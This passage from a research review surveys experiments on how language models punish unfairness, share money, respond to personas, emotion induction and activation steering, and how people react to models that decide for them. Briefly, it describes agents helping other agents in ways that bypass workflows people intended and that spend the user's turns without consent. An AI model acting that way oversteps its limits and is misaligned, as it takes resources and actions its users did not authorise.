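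The experiment shows that asking about feelings changes the decision. Wu and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that models use emotion to guide moral decisions, but there is a simpler explanation than an emotion inside the model. Once a model has written a strongly negative rating, it generates its choice from text that includes that rating, and punishment is more consistent with it. Asking how someone feels about an unfair division may also hint that it is upsetting.

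### Newer models punish less, but not always like people

*Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published with newer models in 2026) used the same kind of game and apparently the same 1,017 adults.

| Player | Rounds with punishment |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B, Instruct version | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B, Thinking version | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
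| GPT-4.1 | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% |
| People | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% |

If the rounds were the same as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, 10 of the 60 had an equal division. A player who punished every unequal division at any price, and no equal one, would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%. The Instruct version of Qwen3 punished at almost exactly that rate, which suggests that the price had almost no effect on its choices.

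Lei and colleagues argue that moderately capable models punish rigidly and that the most capable ones become lenient, as people are. The evidence is thin. The curve they fitted to ten models explains about half of the variation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the human rate, although it had the second-lowest score on the text-only version of the exam they used to measure ability. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score but was more lenient than people, punishing little more than a third as often.

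The instructions told the models to forget that they were AI and to let prosocial values guide their decisions, which may have raised all of the rates. This wording can't explain the differences between models, though, because the same style of instruction produced rates from 13% to 83%.

In other experiments, how often a model punished unfairness depended on the model and its role. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o punished unfairness to someone else in 98 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so in 59. Among DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models, however, the reasoning versions punished more. When GPT-4o was itself the victim, it punished in only 13 trials, so testing it only in that role would have made it look tolerant of unfairness.

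Punishment also has to improve behaviour to benefit strangers. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of agents played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. The models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions to the common project fell most for the models that spent the most on it. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Falling contributions could have caused the punishment rather than the reverse, but either way the groups that paid for punishment didn't get the cooperation that is supposed to justify it.

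### Self-description and choice

Researchers can also compare a model's self-rated altruism with its choices. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated itself on 15 statements about altruism and made 51 choices between a selfish and a generous option. Andric removed a third, balanced option because every model chose it every time in a pilot.

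The models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum on average and chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap". It was widest for Grok 4 Fast, which rated itself at 89% and chose generously 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had the reverse gap, rating itself at 45% and choosing generously 62% of the time.

These two percentages measure different things. A self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7 converts to 77.5%, but that score doesn't commit anyone to being generous in 77.5% of choices, especially when the choice is between keeping all of $100 and donating all of it. The ranking of the models is more informative. Models that rated themselves higher tended to choose more generously, but the correlation was only 0.36, and the true correlation could plausibly be zero.

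To discourage stock answers, Andric also told the models that they were advising a friend, so the friend, not the model, would lose the $100 or the free Saturday. In one scenario, the friend could swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Advice to wait may be selfish on the friend's behalf, or it may be sensible because the friend could drown too.

Another 2025 project, described in Lifeboat Foundation's *Social experiments assess ‘artificial’ altruism displayed by large language models*, explored whether models can simulate human altruism, without claiming that they are altruistic in the human sense. Two researchers from Willamette University and the Laureate Institute for Brain Research conducted the study and published their findings in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Altruism here means benefiting others even at a loss to oneself, and a model can give the answers of someone who accepts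 that loss without losing anything itself.

### Help that uses something up

Zhou, Wang and colleagues complain that research on models' prosocial behaviour has relied mainly on static tasks with an economic framing. In experiments with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, helping can require the model to give up something other than money.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), an agent has a limited number of turns to finish its own task while another agent could use its help. The first agent helped 86% of the time with 15 turns, 43% with 8, and never with 4, although with 4 turns it still completed its own task 98% of the time. Four turns were enough to help, since the rate rose to 87% when the agent was explicitly told to. Without that instruction, it stopped helping as turns became scarce, much as a busy person might. The favours weren't necessarily welcome,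 since the study is about agents whose cooperation bypasses the workflows people intended.

Models may withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that other agents held and could send without penalty. The researchers told all of them to maximise the group's success. Some of the eight models still withheld information, although they gained nothing by it. A refusal to help is therefore weak evidence that a model is protecting its own interests.

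*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) distinguishes these cases by calculating how each move affects the agent's own utility and that of the whole simulated society. A move that raises the society's total utility counts as costless altruism if the agent's own utility stays the same, and as altruistic sacrifice if the agent's utility falls. The models fell into two types, one more egoistic and one more altruistic, and this division persisted when the researchers changed the prompts. But utility is only a number in the simulation, so the models lost nothing outside it, even when they made sacrifices.

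### What a model can sacrifice

People's help counts as altruistic largely because of what they give up, but in most of these experiments a model's sacrifice exists only in the text. The experimenters don't train the model on its score, so paying leaves it no worse off.

People in experiments may also give up very little. In the punishment game, each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost an adult 0.09 yuan, or little more than one US cent. An adult who never punished would have kept 6 yuan over the whole game. People still punished less when the price rose. They can hardly have needed the money, so they were probably treating the points as a score or applying habits from situations where costs matter. This makes the comparison with models more even than it first appears, but it also makes the results weaker evidence of what people would do when helping requires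 a large sacrifice.

A cost that is only described to a model can still be useful. A researcher can raise it step by step to find where the model stops paying, then compare that point with the human response. This shows how the model weighs its stated payoff against fairness or another player's needs. It doesn't show what the model would do if it had something to lose, so human answers about imaginary costs would often be a fairer baseline than human choices with real costs.

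Turns are a better test in one respect, because an agent that uses them for a favour has fewer left for its task. But the turns usually belong to the user, so an agent that neglects its task to help another agent gives up something its user wanted, whereas a person who stays late to help a colleague gives up their own evening. Much of what looks like self-sacrifice in an agent may be generosity with the user's turns, and whether it is welcome depends on what the user would have allowed.

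## What wording, personas and internal features do to giving

Most comparisons describe a model by its average gift under one set of instructions, and that average may depend on the instructions as much as on the model. Researchers can test this by changing one thing, such as a word in the prompt or a value inside the network, and seeing whether the gift changes. If trivial changes alter the gift a lot, the original comparison did not measure a stable tendency.

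### Telling the model who it is

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave three 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a character before each game, using fifteen openings in five groups. One altruistic opening described "a selfless philanthropist", and one selfish opening described "a shrewd businessperson". The control openings called the model a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment, or gave no description. The model then played a dictator game in which it could give $0 to $4 in whole dollars.

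Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, changed a single word. They told Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that it was a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker with $100 to divide, and left out the adjective in a neutral version. (A different Zhang compared models with people on business decisions.)

| Model | Description | Share given | Change from neutral |
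| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Altruistic | 44% | +26 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Cooperative | 38% | +20 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Control | 18% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Selfish | 5% | −13 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Competitive | 3% | −15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generous | 49.1% | +2.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No adjective | 46.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Selfish | 22.1% | −24.3 points |

Both models' gifts moved in the direction of the description, although the difference between GPT-3.5's altruistic and cooperative characters was not statistically significant. Without a description, Llama behaved almost exactly as it did when described as generous. When Zhang and colleagues described it as selfish, it still gave 22.1%, about six points below the human average of 28.3% in Engel's meta-analysis.

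In Phelps and Russell's control condition, GPT-3.5 gave less than people usually do, which is surprising because it gave more than a third of its money in Mei and colleagues' games. The low giving may be due to the instructions. Phelps and Russell told every character that "the object is to earn money for yourself", so the control condition was not neutral about selfishness.

Phelps and Russell also varied details that should make no difference. Some prompts were all in capital letters and others all in lower case. The partner could be "he", "she" or "they", the options could come in either order, and only some prompts asked for an explanation. For each of the fifteen openings, they drew 30 random combinations of these details and treated each combination as a participant, which gave 450 participants in total.

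Their statistical model estimates that, within a group, a participant one standard deviation more generous than average had about 3.8 times the average participant's odds of giving more than any chosen amount. Replacing a control opening with a cooperative one multiplied those odds by about 8 in the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Some of the variation within groups comes from the three openings in each group, but capital letters and pronouns probably contribute too. A researcher who tested only one combination of these could have got a quite unrepresentative answer.

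### Randomly chosen people

Ma used more detailed personas. For each trial, a program randomly chose an age, gender, education, income, occupation and other demographic details, added one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and had the model play as that person. The program also varied the recipient, who could be a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In some trials the dictator could take money as well as give it, and the stake ranged from $10 to $100.

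GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families each played 10,000 times. A version of DeepSeek-R1 served as an additional check. Ma then estimated how each detail affected the share given and compared the direction of each effect with findings from human experiments.

Research on people predicts the direction of the effect for twelve of the details. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 matched ten of these predictions, GPT-4o matched two, and the smallest Phi model matched none. The effects of personas were especially inconsistent across models. A higher household income made five models more generous and Qwen2.5 72B less generous. Personas described as women gave more in the smallest and largest Llama models, but not in the middle one.

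GPT-4o scored low mostly because none of the eight persona details with a predicted direction had a detectable effect on its gifts. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes may have caused this. If so, the result the developers intended also makes GPT-4o less useful to researchers who want to simulate a varied sample of Americans.

Ma's results are more consistent for changes to the situation than for personas. People give more to friends and to strangers they expect to meet, and less when they can also take. Across eleven models, these three changes produced 33 results, of which 24 matched the human direction and none went the opposite way. Ma concludes that the models' similarity to people depends on the model and the prompt and follows no clear pattern, which is true of the personas.

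The other nine showed no significant effect, and five of those came from the smallest Phi and Qwen models. Ma kept only the trials in which a model calculated the payoffs correctly, which left 773 for the Phi model and 535 for the Qwen model. With so few trials, these models may have responded to the situation without the analysis detecting it. By contrast, the larger models had 9,000 trials, enough that even a very small effect can be significant.

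Random personas also didn't make the models' gifts as varied as people's. Most models gave either nothing or half. People's gifts cluster at those amounts too, but in the figures Ma takes from Engel, about four in ten people give something other than nothing, half or everything. Ma also asked the models to predict a described person's choice rather than play that person, and the results were similarly inconsistent.

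### Two ways to make a model sad

In human experiments, sad people tend to divide money more equally. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used two methods of inducing emotions to test whether sadness has the same effect on models that write out their reasoning before answering, mainly Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B.

In the first method, in-context priming, the researchers use the prompt to tell the model to pretend that it feels sad, and they usually include examples of sad writing. In the second, representation-level steering, they change the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. They compare this activity on emotional and neutral texts, find the direction in which it differs, and push the activity in that direction while the model generates its answer.

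Sadness reliably increased how much Qwen3-4B gave as dictator. Tak and colleagues report the increase in standard deviations rather than dollars, so it cannot be compared with the shifts in the table above.

The two methods differed most clearly in choices between a sure payment and a gamble. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Injecting fear instead made it gamble less than usual, but it still responded to the expected payoff, as frightened people do. In general, priming had strong effects that were hard to adjust, while injection's effects were smaller and less reliable but looked more human.

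A written example from the larger Qwen3-8B suggests why priming is so strong. Its reasoning starts with a statement that the user wants it to pretend to be frightened, followed by an account of what a frightened person would choose. Such an experiment may therefore measure what the model has learned about the effects of emotions. For example, if its training text describes sad people as generous, telling the model to be sad partly tells it to give more.

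Injection avoids this problem but can confuse the model. In another Qwen3-8B example, injected fear led the model to repeat parts of the instructions and lose track of the question. An injected emotion also doesn't always have the effect its name suggests. In a task about welfare payments, angry people allocate less to recipients and sad people allocate more, but Qwen3-4B allocated more after an injection of either emotion. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may have mixed anger at a person with moral outrage.

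### Finding features and changing them

Zhang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, but they looked for what distinguishes generous choices from selfish ones. Llama converts text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in each of its 32 layers before choosing the next word. A single number rarely has a meaning a person could name, so researchers look for internal features, which are patterns across many numbers that tend to appear when the text involves a particular topic, tone or idea. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

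Zhang and colleagues began the search with the pair of prompts that differed only in "generous" and "selfish". They recorded Llama's internal activity at the end of each prompt, subtracted one recording from the other, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the difference. They repeated this with eight more pairs that used other sums of money, other phrasings, and adjectives such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that stood out in all nine pairs and always contributed in the same direction, then took the strongest 2,048 from a set of more than eight million.

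To interpret these features, the researchers looked at which words each one made Llama more likely to write. They labelled features that favoured words such as "split", "equal" and "50" as fairness, and those that favoured "zero" or "minimal" as self-interest. The labels are rough, because only one of a feature's ten strongest words had to match a list of keywords. The researchers also sorted the features by the tasks in which each was most active, classing 328 as typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and 327 as typical of quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive.

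This shows only that the features accompany generous or selfish prompts. To test whether the features affect the gift, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They gave Llama the generous prompt but replaced the values of chosen features with those recorded under the selfish prompt.

| Features given their "selfish" values | Change in the average gift |
| --- | --- |
| 328 reasoning features | −10.3 points |
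| 327 quick-judgement features | −1.0 point |
| A random set of similar size from the unclassified features | −0.6 points |

The two adjectives had produced a 27-point gap, so the reasoning features alone accounted for more than a third of it. The reverse replacement made the selfish version more generous.

Patching needs a second prompt to copy values from. For a method that works without one, the researchers combined the differences in the 655 classified features into a steering vector **f** for each layer and added it to Llama's internal activity **h** while it answered the neutral prompt:

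**h**′ = **h** + *α***f**

The sign of *α* determines whether the activity is pushed in the direction associated with generosity (positive) or selfishness (negative), and its size determines how hard. Gifts moved towards an equal split with positive values and towards zero with negative ones.

The same vector also changed Llama's choices in other games. As investor in the trust game, Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with *α* = 1 and 2.8% with *α* = −1. Steering toward generosity also raised contributions to a public good and dictator gifts in games where each dollar given was worth 25 cents or $4 to the recipient. In the ultimatum game, it raised both the amount Llama offered as proposer and the minimum it would accept as responder.

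This last result fits a preference for equal splits better than it fits generosity, because a generous responder would accept less. But the features may only be changing which numbers Llama writes. In all of these games, the answer that Zhang and colleagues count as generous or fair is a larger number, and some of the features make Llama more likely to write "0" or "50".

They tested part of this explanation with three short puzzles that have numerical answers, such as the price of a ball. Steering hardly changed the answers, so the vector doesn't simply make every number larger. It could still pull answers towards half of whatever sum the prompt mentions. Asking how much the dictator keeps would help check this, because a real increase in giving would make that number smaller, but all nine pairs of prompts asked how much the other player gets. The researchers also had Llama divide $100 between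 a safe and a risky investment, and between today and next year, with no other person involved. They plot how steering affected these choices but draw no conclusions from the results.

### What this leaves open about motive

Comparing choices shows only what a model gave. Patching and steering show that particular internal features can change what it gives, and that the same features affect several games. These results are better evidence of why a model gives than its written explanation.

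Changing these features is enough to alter how much Llama gives, but that doesn't show that they normally determine the amount. Other parts of the network may matter more when nobody intervenes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may capture only part of the process.

The features also don't show that Llama cares about the other player. The researchers found them by telling Llama to be generous or selfish, so the features may represent what a generous person would answer. Such features would pass all of these tests even if nothing in the model resembled concern for others.

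Zhang and colleagues also linked some features to emotional words, and about 90% of these were associated more with negative words, such as "sad" and "hate". They suggest that this may have more to do with avoiding guilt than with enjoying generosity. Their patching experiment counts against this idea, because changing the emotional features had little effect on gifts.

Llama's behaviour without steering is another reason not to call it generally kind. Under two neutral prompts from the same researchers, it gave away 46.4% as dictator but sent only 16.4% as investor. A player who was kind, calculating or both would send at least as much as investor as they gave as dictator.

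### Reporting a range

A measured gap between a model's giving and people's therefore applies only to the model version, prompt, sampling setting and date tested. Zhang and colleagues cite *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that models' choices can vary substantially with prompts and task structure. Studies of the same model can also conflict. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 8B's gifts in the dictator game and people's, while Zhang and colleagues found that the model gave nearly half.

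Results from several studies show how much the conclusion can depend on the instructions.

| Study and instructions | GPT-3.5's gift | GPT-4's gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polachek and colleagues: advice to give as little as possible | 15% | 49% |
| Phelps and Russell, control group: the aim is to earn money for yourself | 18% | Not tested |
| Mei and colleagues: no request for an explanation | 35% | 50% |
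| Mei and colleagues: a request to explain the choice | 46% | 50% |

The studies used different versions and sums of money, so wording may not explain all of the variation. People gave about 28% on average, and a researcher could have called GPT-3.5 either stingier or more generous than that, depending on which result they used. GPT-4 gave about half in every test, even when the instructions recommended giving as little as possible, so the evidence that it differs from the human average is much stronger. A researcher with only one result for each model could not have seen that GPT-4 was more consistent.

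The effect of temperature also depends on the model. In Ma's experiment, higher temperatures were associated with larger gifts in two Llama models and smaller gifts in the larger Phi model and DeepSeek-R1. Temperature had no significant effect in the other seven models. Phelps and Russell found no significant effect in GPT-3.5.

Versions of a model with the same name can behave differently. When playing altruistic characters in Phelps and Russell's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two earlier versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated less with uncooperative partners. The November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time, even with a partner who always defected.

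Researchers should test several wordings of the same task and report the lowest, highest and average results. Capital letters and the order of the options should make no difference, so any variation they cause is measurement error. Telling a model to be selfish changes the behaviour requested, and adding an option to take money changes the game. Researchers should compare results from these conditions separately, using human data from the same conditions where available.

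People's choices also depend on wording, as in the games with "boost" and "steal", so the human baseline should be a range too. Ideally, people and models would receive the same set of instructions. If a model gives more than people under every wording, it is probably more generous in that task. If it gives more under only some wordings, the study has mainly measured the effect of its instructions.

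## How people judge and respond to models that share

The people who receive a model's gifts, or whose money it gives away, may not want it to share as a person would. They may expect it to be more generous than a person, or object when it is generous with someone else's money. Their reactions also affect what its generosity achieves.

### The same split from a person and from a model

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured social norms with a method that Krupka and Weber published in 2013. Participants read about a decision and rate how socially appropriate each option is, on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen option matches the most common rating in their group. This gives them a reason to report what they think most people approve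 of, whatever their own opinion, so the ratings describe a norm rather than how people behave.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated the 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the split, and the rest read that the person had left the decision to a language model. In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. In one group, both players were people. In another, a model made the offer on a person's behalf, and in a third, a model responded to the offer on a person's behalf.

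The researchers converted the four ratings to −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, so neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart. The table shows how the average rating changed when a model, instead of a person, made the split or offer. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Making this split (dictator game) | Refusing this offer (ultimatum game) |
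| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.100* | −0.086 |
| 1 | −0.131* | −0.072 |
| 2 | −0.171* | −0.036 |
| 3 | −0.182* | 0.013 |
| 4 | −0.209* | 0.082 |
| 5 | −0.196* | 0.064 |
| 6 | −0.124* | 0.118* |
| 7 | −0.101* | 0.119* |
| 8 | −0.063 | 0.150* |
| 9 | −0.045 | 0.168* |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.169* |

(One of the study's tables prints the first figure as −0.010, but the confidence interval beside it is centred on −0.100.)

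People gave the equal split the highest average rating, whether a person or a model made it. GPT-4 tends to give exactly half, which is the choice people approve of most but not the one most of them make.

Participants still rated eight of the 11 splits lower when they came from a model. These effects are small, and the largest is less than a third of the distance between two neighbouring points on the rating scale. Niszczota and Antoniou also report Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating from the model group is higher than one from the human group, minus the chance that it is lower. It was −0.163 for splits favouring the dictator and −0.047 for those favouring the recipient.

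Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want models to be ungenerous. Some participants did seem to expect more of a model, since nearly twice as many gave their top rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model did it. But the rating of the equal split, which isn't ungenerous, fell about as much as the ratings of slightly selfish ones. Part of the drop may therefore be disapproval of people who leave such a decision to someone else. Participants might have reacted the same way if the dictator had asked a friend to decide, but the experiment had no group to test this.

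In the ultimatum game, participants thought it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's only when the offer was above half. The abstract states the finding without this limit. Participants didn't think a low offer from a model deserved refusal any more than a low offer from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a very generous model seems unfair to the person it represents. But refusing wouldn't correct that unfairness, because if a model offers £8 of its user's £10 and the other player refuses, the user loses the remaining £2 as well. Participants may instead have seen the offer as a mistake that the other player shouldn't profit from.

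Participants had no such objection when a model refused offers on someone's behalf. They did not rate its refusals significantly differently from a person's.

How people act can differ from these norms. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people playing a repeated ultimatum game refused low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and refused high offers from an AI less often. Both findings conflict with the ratings, perhaps because people with money at stake are reluctant to turn down £8.

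### What people do when a model decides

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games online for real money. In every game, ChatGPT could make one player's decision. In some versions of the experiment it took over at random, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. That player kept the earnings whether or not ChatGPT decided. In most versions, the other player made two decisions, one to apply if the person had decided and one if ChatGPT had. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's choices in advance from a version released in January 2023.

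| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned when trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated when joint cooperation paid best | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular of five planets, when matching answers paid more | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered in an ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
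| Lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

People were less trusting, less generous and less cooperative towards ChatGPT in every game, although the lowest offer they would accept changed very little. A person received whatever ChatGPT earned, so offering ChatGPT less also meant offering that person less.

ChatGPT's behaviour gave participants little reason for this. It always cooperated in both cooperation games, and in the ultimatum game it offered more than people did and accepted lower offers. It acted selfishly only in the trust game, where it returned little. But participants got no feedback between games, so they were reacting to what they expected of ChatGPT. In a questionnaire, they rated it as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when it made the other player's decision. Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly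 reduce the effect, and neither did basing its choices on the other player's answers to seven personality questions.

Asking for both decisions side by side may have exaggerated the difference by suggesting that the two situations call for different answers. In another version, participants made a single decision without knowing whether the other player had delegated, and they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected a good deal of delegation. Players did in fact delegate 41% of decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when they could not. Dvorak and colleagues warn that rules requiring people to disclose their use of AI could therefore have unintended harms.

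### When more generosity brings less cooperation

People cooperate less with machines than with other people, which psychologists call the *machine penalty*. If this is because they expect machines to be selfish, they should cooperate more with a machine that reliably cooperates. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three agents based on GPT-4. The prompts told a cooperative agent to seek the best joint result and a selfish agent to maximise its own points. A third, "fair" agent balanced its own interest against the joint interest but gave slightly more weight to its own.

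The researchers recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, either with people or with one kind of agent, and had a new partner each round. Before choosing, the two players sent each other two messages, in which they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. The students earned 63 yuan on average. Half of them knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the following results come from that half.

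| Students' partner | Partner's behaviour | Students' cooperation, compared with human partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair agent | Mostly cooperated | 0.11 standard deviations lower, not significant |
| Cooperative agent | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 standard deviations lower |
| Selfish agent | Mostly defected | 0.97 standard deviations lower |

The cooperative agent was the most generous of the three, but students cooperated with it less than with the fair agent. They never met the same partner twice, so nobody could retaliate against a student who defected. Over ten rounds, students could also learn that agents of this kind were safe to exploit. The researchers paid students for accurate guesses about how often others in their group cooperated. Guesses in the cooperative agent's group split into high and low. Students who played with the fair agent expected more cooperation from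 each other than students in any other group did, including those who played with people.

Wang and colleagues also emphasise that fair agents sometimes broke their promises. Cooperative agents kept theirs, and selfish agents often broke them. Students cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally, but this result mostly repeats the comparison between the three agents, which differed in other ways too. It therefore doesn't show that an agent should break a few promises. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

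Students in the experiment cooperated less when the agent was unconditionally generous, which is evidence against the view that a more generous model is always better. Those who defected against the cooperative agent benefited, and nobody in the experiment was worse off as a result. If the agent had been bargaining for a user, that user would have lost out because of its generosity.

Wang and colleagues' result may depend on participants never meeting the same partner again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, keeping the same partner from round to round. They cooperated 49% of the time without communication and 84% when they could chat with it before the first round. With chat, they cooperated at least as much as people did with a human partner. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating and rarely defected first, but people did not generally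 exploit it. They tended to cooperate with it unconditionally but to reciprocate with other people. Wang and colleagues' students could chat too, so communication alone doesn't explain the difference between the studies, which may come from the longer relationship, the newer model or the different participants.

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, by Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, reports on a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased their cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but they still cooperated more with partners they assumed to be human. The gap disappeared only when players could do both.

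### Simulated effects on groups

These experiments recorded the choices of real people over a few rounds. Researchers have used simulations to study how machines might change cooperation in a whole population. In these simulations, simple programs take the place of people, and the strategies that earn the most become more common.

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated a public goods game in groups of five. (The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*, according to Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, an article from Michigan State University.) Each player contributes one unit of money or nothing, and the shared pool grows by a factor *r*. If *N* of the other four players contribute, the payoffs are

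contribute: *r*(*N* + 1)/5 − 1

keep the money: *rN*/5

Contributing changes a player's payoff by *r*/5 − 1, however many others contribute, so a player who cares only about money contributes if *r* is above 5.

This explains why machines that always contribute didn't help. They made *N* larger, which benefited contributors and free riders equally, so the simulated players contributed no more than before. When players could control how often the machines contributed, the players evolved to make the machines pay into the pool while keeping their own money.

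Hintze and Adami then had the machines copy the player whose turn was being evaluated. If a share *ρ* of the other four players are copying machines, a player who contributes brings in 4*ρ* further contributions on average, and contributing pays when

*r* ≥ 5 / (4*ρ* + 1)

The threshold is 5 with no copying machines, about 1.7 when half of the other players are copying machines, and 1 when all of them are. In the MobLab public goods game, a single copying machine would be enough for a contributor to break even, because the dollar it puts in would return the 50 cents the contributor loses by giving a dollar.

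The abstract recommends "designing AI agents to mimic human players", but this is not a reason to train models on human data. These machines copied one particular player's choice in the same round, and copying worked because the machine's contribution depended on the player's own. A model that reproduced the general spread of human contributions would contribute just as much to a group with a free rider as to one without. By the formula, it would give a selfish player no more reason to contribute than a machine that always contributed.

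Real agents would also find it hard to copy a choice perfectly and instantly. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* reports that the researchers don't think their results apply directly to the real world.

Models could also influence cooperation by judging people. Someone might ask a chatbot whether a colleague behaved badly by refusing a favour, then use the answer to decide whether to help that colleague in future. Helping people because of their reputation for helping others is called indirect reciprocity. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) studied it with 43,200 prompts in which one person helps or refuses to help another, who has a good or bad reputation. The researchers asked 21 models, the newest from early 2025, to give the potential helper a good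 or bad reputation.

All but one of the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse. Their judgments differed on how to treat someone with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues compared the models' judgments with four norms from the theory of indirect reciprocity and simulated how much cooperation each would support.

| Norm | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation in the simulation |
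| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The simulation had 100 players, who could help everyone, help nobody or help only those with a good reputation. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging, so it supported the most cooperation.

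This ranking assumes that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. When the simulated players kept separate opinions, Llama 3.3's norm produced almost no cooperation. Under stern judging, one disagreement easily leads to another. If Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks badly of him, everyone who thinks well of Ben will think badly of Anna. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was closer to image score, supported only moderate cooperation but was less disrupted by private opinions.

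Pires and colleagues also told some of the models to maximise cooperation. Those models' judgements moved towards image score, a norm under which every refusal to help is bad, even refusing someone who never helps others. When reputations are shared, image score supports less cooperation than simple standing, under which refusing such a person is acceptable. The models apparently interpreted the goal as an instruction to always praise helping and blame refusing.

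The simulation also assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its verdict, which the researchers acknowledge is unproven. They compared the models with theoretical norms and did not collect people's verdicts on the same stories, so the results can't show whether a model would make people's judgements better or worse.

### Advice about a donation

People don't necessarily follow a model's advice, even when they like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

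| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. People gave away 27% to 31% of the prize, close to Engel's average for dictator games.

The evidence that ChatGPT's advice had no effect is weak, though. Comparing ChatGPT's advice with no advice, Maier and colleagues calculated that the donations were 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had some effect. The intervals in the table range from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so a large increase is unlikely, but a moderate decrease is still possible.

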